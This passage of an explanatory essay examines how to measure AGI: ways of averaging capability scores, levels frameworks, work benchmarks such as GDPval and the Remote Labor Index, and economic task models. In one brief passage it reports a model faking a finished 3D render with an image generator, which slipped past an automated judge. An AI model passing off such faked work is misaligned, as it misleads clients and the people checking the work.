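As support, he notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. He also compares GPT-4's 7 with its score of about 6 percent on a set of very hard reasoning tasks. This is poor evidence, because a benchmark's designers can produce almost any percentage by making the questions easier or harder. If GPT-5 scored 57 percent on some other benchmark, the same argument would favor the arithmetic mean.

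### Zeros and the range of exponents

GPT-5's coherence score depends heavily on its zero for memory storage. With any exponent well below zero, that one score reduces the mean to almost nothing, whatever the other nine are. Nearly half of the range therefore adds nothing to the coherence score, and the result depends largely on the range chosen. GPT-5 would get 45 if the exponents ran from 0 to 1, and 12 if they ran from −3 to 1.

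Fourati chose the range −1 to 1 because the mean becomes too insensitive below it, while the arithmetic mean alone hides serious gaps. These are reasons to want a score that is neither too harsh nor too lenient, but they don't show how much worse off anyone is when a system lacks an ability.

The number that replaces the zero matters too.

| Replacement for GPT-5's zero (out of 100) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
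|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 24 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 1 | 57 | 39 | 9 | 36 |

Fourati describes the replacement as a minimal detectable competence, or a measurement noise floor. But the published scores are in whole points out of 10, so graders can't tell 0 out of 100 from 1 out of 100. By his own reasoning, a replacement of 1 would be at least as natural as 0.0001, and it would raise GPT-5's score by more than half.

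The problem is much smaller without zeros. Fourati also applied his method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an arithmetic mean of 72 and a coherence score of 67. But a low score on one of these benchmarks may only mean that the test is hard. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 to 57, but a lower harmonic mean, 11 to 17. More than 60 percent of the sum of reciprocals that determines GPT-5.1's harmonic mean comes from a set of very hard mathematics contest problems, where it scored 1 percent. Most well-educated adults would probably do no better. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, 100 at least represents a human standard, whereas 100 percent on a benchmark only means that every answer was right.

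### Whether an exponent needs a use

Some comparisons don't depend on the exponent. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks at least as high on every power mean. A system that scores 100 in every domain also scores 100 on every power mean. The exponent matters when comparing systems with different strengths and when measuring how much a system has improved. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the arithmetic mean doubled and Fourati's measure more than tripled.

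For those claims, it is hard to justify an exponent without naming a use for the system. Suppose a translation agency sends GPT-5 separate short documents and never refers back to earlier ones. Long-term memory storage is then almost irrelevant, and GPT-5's zero on it should have little or no weight at any exponent. If the same agency wants an assistant that learns each client's preferences over a year, the zero may rule GPT-5 out, however good its mathematics is. Averaging over exponents gives the same score for both jobs, so it would be right for either one only by luck.

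Fourati argues in defense that the listed abilities are essential to general intelligence, so a system that lacks one isn't general. This is a workable definition but a very strict one. A deaf mathematician might score close to zero in auditory processing, yet few people would say that her intelligence is less than half as general as a hearing colleague's. Fourati concedes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and that a system with a gap in an essential ability should not be described as having achieved some fraction of AGI. These concessions count against his own percentage as well as the arithmetic one.

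### Memory, context and double counting

A total also depends on how the list divides up abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities, with a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues split into two domains. Later versions of the theory also separate the two, so the split isn't arbitrary. But merging them and averaging their scores gives GPT-5 a long-term memory score of 20 out of 100 and leaves it with no zeros. Its arithmetic mean then rises from 57 to 61, and its coherence score from 23 to about 54.

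Fourati imagines a GPT-6 that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 for memory storage. By his formula, that system would also get about 54, so redrawing the list changes the score as much as a substantial improvement in the model. His measure is meant to be stricter than the arithmetic mean, but it is also far more sensitive to the choice of list.

The split matters because developers often use a long context to make up for missing long-term memory. The context is the text a model can take into account at once, such as the conversation so far or a whole collection of code. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tests, the system has to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. A system could pass by keeping the whole conversation in its context. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and don't count it as storage. They argue that it is inefficient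 and costly, and that it doesn't work for weeks of accumulated material.

They are right about the long run. If an assistant takes in 30,000 tokens a day, a context of a million tokens fills up in about 33 days, and then some of it has to be removed to make room. Searching saved notes would extend that limit, but finding a fact in a file is different from getting better at a job through practice. For the address, however, the context is a nearly perfect substitute. How well one ability replaces another therefore varies even between tests in the same domain.

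What counts as memory also depends on what we include in the system. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the model's own cognitive abilities, so they treat a notes file as outside help. A customer who buys the model and the file together cares only whether the assistant remembers the address. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that graders should disclose the choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle, including the conditions for memory tests, the weights and the way of combining scores.

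Refusing to count a long context as storage avoids one case of double counting. Hendrycks and colleagues note that better handling of long contexts already shows up in the reading score, where GPT-5 gained a point for comprehension. It could also help with questions about long videos, which count towards the working memory score. If graders accepted a long context as storage too, they could award up to 10 more points partly for the same improvement.

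Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their domains are "deeply interdependent" and that many tests require several abilities at once. GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing, plus 8 for the parts of working memory that use them. It probably lost more on speed tests that involve pictures. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 are in these visual, auditory and cross-modal categories. Counting vision in several domains would be fair if vision mattered for many kinds of work, but it raises vision's real weight well above the stated 10 percent.

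Interdependence also weakens Fourati's case for a penalty. He argues that a good reasoning score shouldn't make up for a poor working memory, because poor memory limits reasoning. But if it does, it has already lowered the reasoning score. Suppose poor memory lowers a system's memory score from 90 to 20 and its reasoning score from 90 to 50. The arithmetic mean falls from 90 to 35, and 20 of those 55 points come from the lower reasoning score. The geometric mean falls a little further, to about 32. That extra penalty needs a separate reason, such as a job that requires both abilities together.

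### Levels and profiles without a total

Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" places systems in a grid of performance and generality instead of adding scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe its performance levels: "Competent" requires a system to match the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" requires it to outperform everyone. The Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the grid in which a general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general.

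GPT-5's scores can illustrate the rule that a system must reach the level on "most" tasks. If the ten domains count as the tasks, GPT-5 passes with a bar of 40 out of 100, which it reaches in eight domains, but just misses with a bar of 50, which it reaches in only five. These scores are not percentiles, so they can't be used to assign GPT-5 a level. "Most" could also mean most kinds of task, most working hours or most of the economic value, and each would give a different answer. The condition about learning new skills is firmer, because other strengths can't make up for failing it. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, contrasts the vague "wide range" of tasks with the ten named abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. The list is clearer about what it covers, but it needs weights, which the grid doesn't.

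The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, publishes nine separate scales. Each has five levels, from problems that AI has solved up to the full human ability. The OECD released them in June 2025 with ratings from November 2024:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory |
| 2 to 3 | Metacognition and critical thinking |
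| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

OECD experts put language models at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory even though these models can't learn in real time. Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage separately, and they give GPT-5 zero on it for much the same weakness. On the OECD's scale, this weakness keeps a system from reaching level 4, which requires learning step by step through interaction. A single level can also cover uneven abilities. In problem solving, language models can handle questions in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they solve are closer to level 1. The table's level 2 for problem solving comes from older logic-based programs that are excellent at well-defined planning.

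These levels describe the state of the art across the whole field, so no single system has the profile in the table. A chatbot may set the level for language and a factory robot the level for manipulation. Nine specialized products could together reach every level, so the scales measure the breadth of AI technology rather than the generality of any one system.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This amounts to using the minimum, the strictest average, though only for judging whether a system has reached the benchmark, not for measuring progress towards it. The OECD also lists overlapping capabilities among the problems it still has to manage. For example, continuous learning is part of the top level for both language and vision. The OECD planned a first update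 for early 2026, but the 2024 ratings still appear to be the latest.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) goes further. It uses a system's worst result within each family of tests, and a system must meet a minimum score in every family to reach a level. Using the worst result among the narrower abilities behind each of GPT-5's domain scores would give it full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, half marks in general knowledge, and zero in the other seven domains. It would get zero for speed even though it reads, writes and calculates quickly.

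Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, announced in March 2026, is also based on a list of human abilities. According to an AI-generated summary on Endigest, it names ten: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of people, then locate each system's result within the human distribution. This comparison would make scores on easy and hard tests more comparable, since solving 1 percent of contest problems would no longer look like a serious weakness if most people solved none. Abilities such as reasoning and problem solving would still overlap. Many of the tests did not exist when Google announced the framework, and it launched a public competition to build them.

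## Paid work measured by tasks and by whole projects

A list of mental abilities doesn't show how much paid work a system could do. OpenAI instead defines AGI by paid work, as a technology that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also seems to provide weights for different kinds of work, which other measures lack. Prices show how much people will pay for bookkeeping or nursing, although automation changes those prices.

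### Weights that move with the thing measured

Suppose an economy spends 60 percent of its money on bookkeeping and 40 percent on nursing. An AI system then takes over all the bookkeeping, and the price of bookkeeping falls by 90 percent. AI now does 60 percent of the work as measured by the old spending shares, but its share under the new ones depends on how much more bookkeeping people buy at the lower price.

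| Bookkeeping bought per unit of nursing | Elasticity of substitution | AI's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0 | 13% |
| About 3 times as much | 0.5 | 32% |
| 10 times as much | 1 | 60% |
| 100 times as much | 2 | 94% |

The system has the same abilities in every row, but it does "most" of the valuable work only in the last two. Economists call this an index-number problem.

In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor ParrotRobot (2025) illustrates this with farming. More than half of people in England once worked in agriculture, but nobody would say that farm machines account for half of today's economic value. ParrotRobot would therefore weight tasks by their value after the economy has adjusted, and would count AGI as having arrived only if AI can still do more than half of the work by value. A reader preferred today's weights, arguing that someone in 1800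 who asked how much of the 2025 economy depended on farm machinery would get a tiny number, as they would for top hats, and might conclude that neither invention mattered much.

The reader also worried about a future in which AI does all remote work for almost nothing while manual work by humans remains valuable. Weights from that future economy would make this AI look minor. ParrotRobot answered that people living then wouldn't say they had AGI, because the AI still couldn't do most of what they did. Both sets of weights are reasonable, since today's show how much of current work AI could take over and the later ones show how much would be left for people.

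In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the AI researcher Togelius (2024) objects to the definition altogether. He argues that when machines take over some work, people find new work that nobody could have imagined, and he thinks it preposterous to claim that a technology would outperform us at jobs we invented in response to it. He adds that a language model sent back to the distant past would have little economic use because it can't milk cows or harvest wheat.

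Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) disagree about new jobs in *Remote Labor Index*. When electronic calculators replaced human ones, the people retrained for jobs that the calculators couldn't do, but a system with general cognitive skills could do the new jobs too. Togelius's objection therefore assumes that the system isn't very general. A list of current tasks can't resolve the disagreement, because the jobs in dispute don't exist yet.

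Mazeika and colleagues also use a practical way to hold the weights still. They fix a set of projects and track how much cheaper it becomes to complete all of them, as a consumer price index does with a basket of goods:

autoflation = 1 − [Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) ÷ Σ human cost]

In the bookkeeping example, this gives 1 − (6 + 40) ÷ 100, or 54 percent, regardless of how much bookkeeping people later buy. The basket will go out of date, and someone has to decide when to replace it.

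### Separate tasks and complete projects

Two tests published in October 2025 try to measure paid work directly, and their results differ widely. The first, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), takes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP and, within each, selects the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

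The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of complete freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, with the original brief, the input files and the finished work. One project is to make a 3D model and five product animations for a set of earbuds.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories |
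| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Which of two unlabeled deliverables is better | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The GDPval figures are the share of comparisons that the AI's work wins or ties. The 84.9 percent figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, which reports 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The highest July 2026 RLI result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026) reports that result as 16.1 percent in *Import AI 464*.

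Newer models have GDPval results only from a third party. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models on an adapted version of the tasks, using Elo points, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* with 1,866 points, nine ahead of the next model, which is practically a tie. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra would lose about 56 percent of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task on average and Sol took 45, so the newer model may have done less work on each task. These points can't be converted into win rates against people. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that, in an earlier version, an AI judge compared the models only with one another.

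Weights can also make a large difference within one test. In the RLI, Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2 percent of the total cost ($1,720 of $143,991).

### What the gap can and cannot show

Comparing GPT-5.5's two scores gives only weak evidence that doing separate tasks well isn't enough to finish a whole job, though the claim itself may be true.

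If an average RLI project were four GDPval tasks in a row, and GPT-5.5 had an independent 84.9 percent chance at each, it would complete 0.849⁴, or 52 percent, of the projects. A completion rate of 6.3 percent would require about 17 such tasks per project. The RLI's data also don't fit this model, because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current systems can fail to transcribe music that a professional would transcribe quickly, yet may finish in minutes a coding job that would take a professional a long time.

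The difference in content probably explains a lot of the gap in scores. Brand and Burnham note that graders had to be able to judge RLI projects by looking or listening, which tilts the test towards multimedia work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, at which AI systems are strong, because graders couldn't easily evaluate it on a web page. GDPval mostly consists of research and writing. AI agents' successes on the first RLI tests were often in writing reports, coding data visualizations, or making sounds and images, so the same systems might have scored much higher on projects like GDPval's.

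An AI report can win in GDPval by beating a mediocre human report and still need correcting before a client would accept it. On the RLI, the standard was usually work that a freelancer had already delivered to a client. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and random disagreement of this kind pulls scores towards the middle. RLI graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two people who each rejected 97.5 percent of the work at random would agree 95 percent of the time.

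The software around the models also differed. In the first RLI tests, agents had an hour per project and often lacked suitable programs. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor where needed, and a second agent that criticized the work before submission. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects these changes as well as better models. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues similarly raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its files and formatting.

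Nobody seems to have run a clean test, which would use the same projects for both measurements. Researchers could split each freelance project into its parts, have a system do the parts separately and then the whole, and ask the same graders whether they would accept the results. Any remaining gap in acceptance between the parts and the whole would come from combining the parts.

A perfect RLI score would not show that a system can do a whole job, since the test leaves out teamwork and talking to clients. GDPval gives the system all the context it needs at the start, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less. Brand and Burnham expect systems with high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

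Checking is expensive, and automated checking is still unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.3 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 made a bathroom look finished by using an image generator instead of rendering its crude 3D model, and graders could only notice this by opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the systems in roughly the right order.

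Autoflation ignores the cost of failed attempts, since its formula includes the price of AI work only when the work succeeds. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. A client who spent all of that on every project would pay about $950 for each success, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. Many runs may have cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to pay somebody to check which ones had succeeded.

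### Adding up savings

Turning task results into a figure for the whole economy requires a rule for combining them. The simplest is to add. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the clearest example, because it needs only two quantities:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For the first quantity, Acemoglu started with the roughly 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, that AI could affect. He assumed that about 23 percent of these would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent. For the second, he took a labor saving of about 27 percent, the average from experiments on professional writing and customer support. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4 percent. The result is

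0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by about 0.66 percent over ten years. He then lowered the estimate to about 0.53 percent because the experiments he relied on covered fairly easy tasks, and AI would save less on hard ones.

The estimate is only as accurate as these inputs, which date from 2023 or earlier, when the tools were chatbots and autocomplete. If AI affected twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be four times as large. The estimate also leaves out new products and tasks that AI makes possible.

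Additive estimates assume that tasks are independent, so that a saving on one task is worth the same whatever happens to the others. By Hulten's theorem, this is a good approximation for small savings even when tasks depend on each other, but not for large ones. In the bookkeeping example, the first 10 percent off the price of bookkeeping saves 6 percent of all spending. After the price has fallen by 90 percent, another 10 percent off saves only 1.3 percent if people buy no more bookkeeping than before. Additive estimates are therefore most reliable when AI's effects are small.

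### When one step affects the value of another

Michael Kremer's O-ring model, published in 1993, is about as far from adding as one can get. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A product takes n steps, each with a quality q between 0 and 1, and the qualities multiply:

Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the value of the product when every step goes perfectly. With 20 steps at q = 0.95 each, the average score is 95 percent, but the product is worth only 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of B. Making ten of the steps perfect raises this to 60 percent, and raising all 20 to 0.99 brings it to 82 percent. If q is read as the chance that a step succeeds, Ord's constant failure rates involve the same multiplication.

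The gain from improving one step now depends on the other steps. Raising one step from 0.95 to 1 adds 1.9 percentage points when the other 19 are at 0.95, and 4.1 points when they are at 0.99. So two firms could buy the same AI tool for the same task and gain very different amounts.

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb add a worker who has to divide a fixed amount of time between the steps. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose someone has eight hours for four steps, and the quality of each step is the hours spent on it divided by four, up to 1. Spending two hours on each step gives each a quality of 0.5, and multiplying the four qualities gives 0.5⁴, or about 0.063.

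A machine then takes over one step at a quality of only 0.3. The worker now has 2 hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three steps, so their quality rises to 0.67 and the product rises to 0.089. The machine is clearly worse than the worker at this step, but it still raises output by 42 percent. A second identical machine, taking over another step, would raise the product only to 0.090. Testing the machine on each step separately would not reveal either result.

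Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, adding up the automation risk of each task overstates how many workers AI will displace. Workers' pay can even rise, because the steps they still do become more valuable.

The order of the steps can also matter. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study production in which every step is necessary and AI can carry out several consecutive steps, which they call a chain. They show that a firm may do best to give AI a step that people are better at, if that step lies between two that suit AI.

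In an invented three-step job, the steps cost a person 10, 4 and 10, and cost the AI 1, 6 and 1. Each time the AI hands over its work, someone has to spend 5 checking it.

| Who does the steps | Cost |
|---|---|
| Person, person, person | 24 |
| AI, person, AI | 16 |
| AI, AI, AI | 13 |

The person costs less than the AI at the middle step, but having the person do it adds a check. If the two steps that suit AI came first, the firm could have the AI do both and the person do the remaining step, for a total cost of 11. The number of steps AI can do is the same in both arrangements.

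Demirer, Horton and Immorlica also find that better AI doesn't always bring steadily larger returns, and that how people use AI fits their model. A step is more likely to go to AI if neighboring steps do, and AI does more of the steps when the ones it can do are close together. Neighboring steps also tend to be similar, which could explain part of this pattern.

Unlike test scores, usage data show where people find AI worth using, including in workflows no test covers. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, matches conversations with Claude to a government list of occupational tasks. But people may use a system for something it does badly, or never try it on something it does well. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage and adoption lagging indicators because companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology.

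### From writing code to releasing software

Researchers can follow AI's effects through a whole production process in software, because developers leave a record at each stage. They write code, save groups of changes as "commits", submit these for review in "pull requests", and package a version for users as a "release". *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses such records for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, together with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools.

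They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. They then measured how each developer's output changed relative to the weeks before adoption. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone until they finish the task.

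| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Adding across the commits row gives the headline figure of about 180 percent more coding activity, and adding across the last row gives 30 percent more releases. Eastwood reported both figures for MIT's business school in *AI boosts worker productivity* in September 2026. The 180 percent includes autonomous agents, but the 30 percent excludes them because they can't release software themselves. Without agents, the increase in commits is about 145 percent, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

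The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter. Total coding therefore rose by less than the headline figure. The release figures cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, a much smaller and probably more active group. That could exaggerate the drop from commits to releases, although Demirer, Musolff and Yang report that the pattern holds at different levels of earlier activity.

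Developers might also adopt a tool when they have a lot of work to do, which would make any tool look productive. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, commits showed a lasting increase of about 23 percent. That is far below the 109 percent for supervised agents, and it may reflect a real gain in productivity from Docker.

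A bigger difficulty is that releases vary in size. If AI lets a developer put twice as many features into each version, users get more software but the number of releases stays the same. Data from four app marketplaces help a little. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

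Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a CES function at each stage, which combines the output of the previous stage with the effort that goes into this one. If output from the previous stage is multiplied by A while effort stays the same, this stage's output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets 1 percent more from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution that fits the data is 0.25 (ρ = −3), so more code is a very poor substitute for more reviewing. With θ at 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, ten times as much raises it by 26 percent, and so does an unlimited amount.

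The elasticity is inferred from a model, so it depends on the model's form and on the assumption that developers don't shift their time from writing code to reviewing it. Many presumably will, and AI tools are getting better at reviewing too. In this model, those changes would matter more than further improvements in writing code, because doubling both code and reviewing effort doubles output, while extra code alone can raise it by at most 26 percent.

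## Task models of the whole economy

Data from the software industry can't show what AI would do to nursing or construction. Economists who study total output apply the CES function to every task in an economy at once. Most of their models represent the generality of AI as a single number, the share of tasks it can do. How much a given share raises total output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

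### One threshold for all tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into very small tasks. Teaching an economics course, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. The paper ranks these tasks by complexity, meaning the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Adding two numbers takes one operation, while walking over rough ground takes a great many, although people find it easy.

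At any moment there is a threshold of complexity. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, and only people can do the tasks above it. Φ stands for the share of tasks below the threshold. Korinek and Suh choose units so that one unit of capital does as much work on these tasks as one unit of labor. As long as capital is plentiful, firms use it for every task below the threshold and use people for the rest. A CES function with σ below 1 then gives total output:

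Y = A [Φ^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is all the capital in the economy, L is all the labor, and A is general productivity. With σ = 0.5 and A = L = 1, this simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]. The table applies this formula to two economies, one with 100 times the capital of the other.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with 10 units of capital | Output with 1,000 units of capital |
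|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 |
| 100% | 11 | 1,001 |

In the economy with less capital, output stops rising once machines can do about 91 percent of tasks. From then on, people and machines are interchangeable at the margin, and output is A(K + L), whatever σ is. Broader AI adds nothing unless there is more capital to run it on. In the other economy, automating the last 10 percent of tasks multiplies output by nearly eleven. Wages do not always follow output. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the total wage bill grows until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards it falls by about 85 percent.

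Putting all tasks in one order is a strong assumption, because it means that a system able to do one task can also do every task that needs less computation. Two systems can't have different strengths, since the better one can do everything the other can. Under the metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which plots success against difficulty, every system in this model would have infinite generality, so breadth and level are the same thing. Real systems are much more uneven. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. If two real systems could each do a different half of all tasks, an economy that used both could do every task. Φ therefore describes the technology available to an economy, not the generality of any one system.

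The threshold rises exponentially, in line with computing power, but how fast Φ rises depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity. Nobody has measured this, so Korinek and Suh try several possibilities, all compatible with the same progress in computing. If task complexity has no upper limit, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never automate them all. At 2 percent a year, it would take about 34 years to go from half of all tasks to three quarters. If the limits of the human brain put a maximum on complexity, Φ can instead rise by the same number of percentage points each year until it reaches 100 percent. They assume this takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another.

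*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, replaces the steadily rising threshold with effective compute. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which developers divide between training AI systems and running them. Together, these two uses determine the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each. The extra output then funds more investment. Breadth in this model therefore depends on investment, but effective compute is a doubtful index because the same design improvement can be equivalent to different multiples of compute on different tasks. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the model leaves out data and assumes a fixed set of tasks.

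### What 90 percent of tasks is worth

Suppose an economy consists of equally weighted tasks that each produce 1 unit. AI takes over 90 percent of them and produces 100 times as much of each. With σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the tasks:

1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/1) = 9.2

If the people who used to do the 90 percent of tasks now done by AI do nothing else, output can't rise above 10, even if AI becomes infinitely productive, because the remaining tasks produce no more than before. If those people all move to the remaining 10 percent, those tasks have ten times as many workers and produce ten times as much. With AI 100 times as productive at its tasks, output is then 1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/10), or about 53, and it approaches 100 as AI's productivity rises further.

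| σ | Output if displaced workers stop working | Limit | Output if they move to the other tasks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 | none | 79 | none |
| 2 | 83 | none | 87 | none |

*GATE* lets users choose either extreme, and a real economy would fall somewhere between them. The movement of workers matters more than any further improvement in the AI when σ is low, but hardly matters when σ is 2.

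The value of σ also determines whether output rises more when AI can do more tasks or when it becomes more productive at the tasks it already does. With σ = 0.5 and no movement of workers between tasks, extending AI from 90 to 95 percent of tasks raises output from 9.2 to about 17, while making it ten times as productive at the original 90 percent raises output only to 9.9. With σ = 2, the same extension raises output from 83 to 91, while the tenfold productivity increase raises it to about 816. A measure of generality therefore predicts economic effects much better if tasks are poor substitutes.

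*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of model to research teams with a fixed budget. The model separates the share of research tasks AI can do, AI's productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. With σ = 0.5, and AI and people initially costing the same, Jones's formula implies that research would be four times as fast if AI did half of the tasks for free, and 6.8 times as fast if AI did 90 percent of them at a tenth of the cost of people.

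*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) also separates the share of tasks automated from productivity, but in its formula better AI can reduce output. To keep low substitution from shrinking the effect of better AI, Nayebi multiplies the weight of the automated tasks, rather than the capital, by a power of AI capability. When σ is below 1, a larger weight on those tasks lowers output unless capital also grows. For example, with σ = 0.5, equal amounts of capital and labor, and half of all tasks automated, doubling AI capability would cut output by 60 percent.

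### Weak links

A weak link is a task whose low output limits the whole economy because nothing else can replace it. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think weak links will slow the effects of AI for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, work out how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same:

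new output ÷ old output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that now goes to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. As a rough stand-in for cognitive work, they use half of all labor income, or a third of GDP. If that work became infinitely productive, the formula implies that GDP would rise by about 19 percent at their preferred σ of 0.3 (they report 18) and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, GDP would more than triple. These figures exclude anything the displaced workers might produce in other jobs.

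They choose 0.3 for two reasons. First, most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are below 1, and one literature review argues for an average of 0.3. They treat this as an upper bound on σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute than tasks are. Second, the share of business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. One would expect this if abundant computing were a poor substitute for everything else. It is good evidence against a high σ, because few inputs have ever become so abundant, and computers took over more tasks during those years, which should have raised their share.

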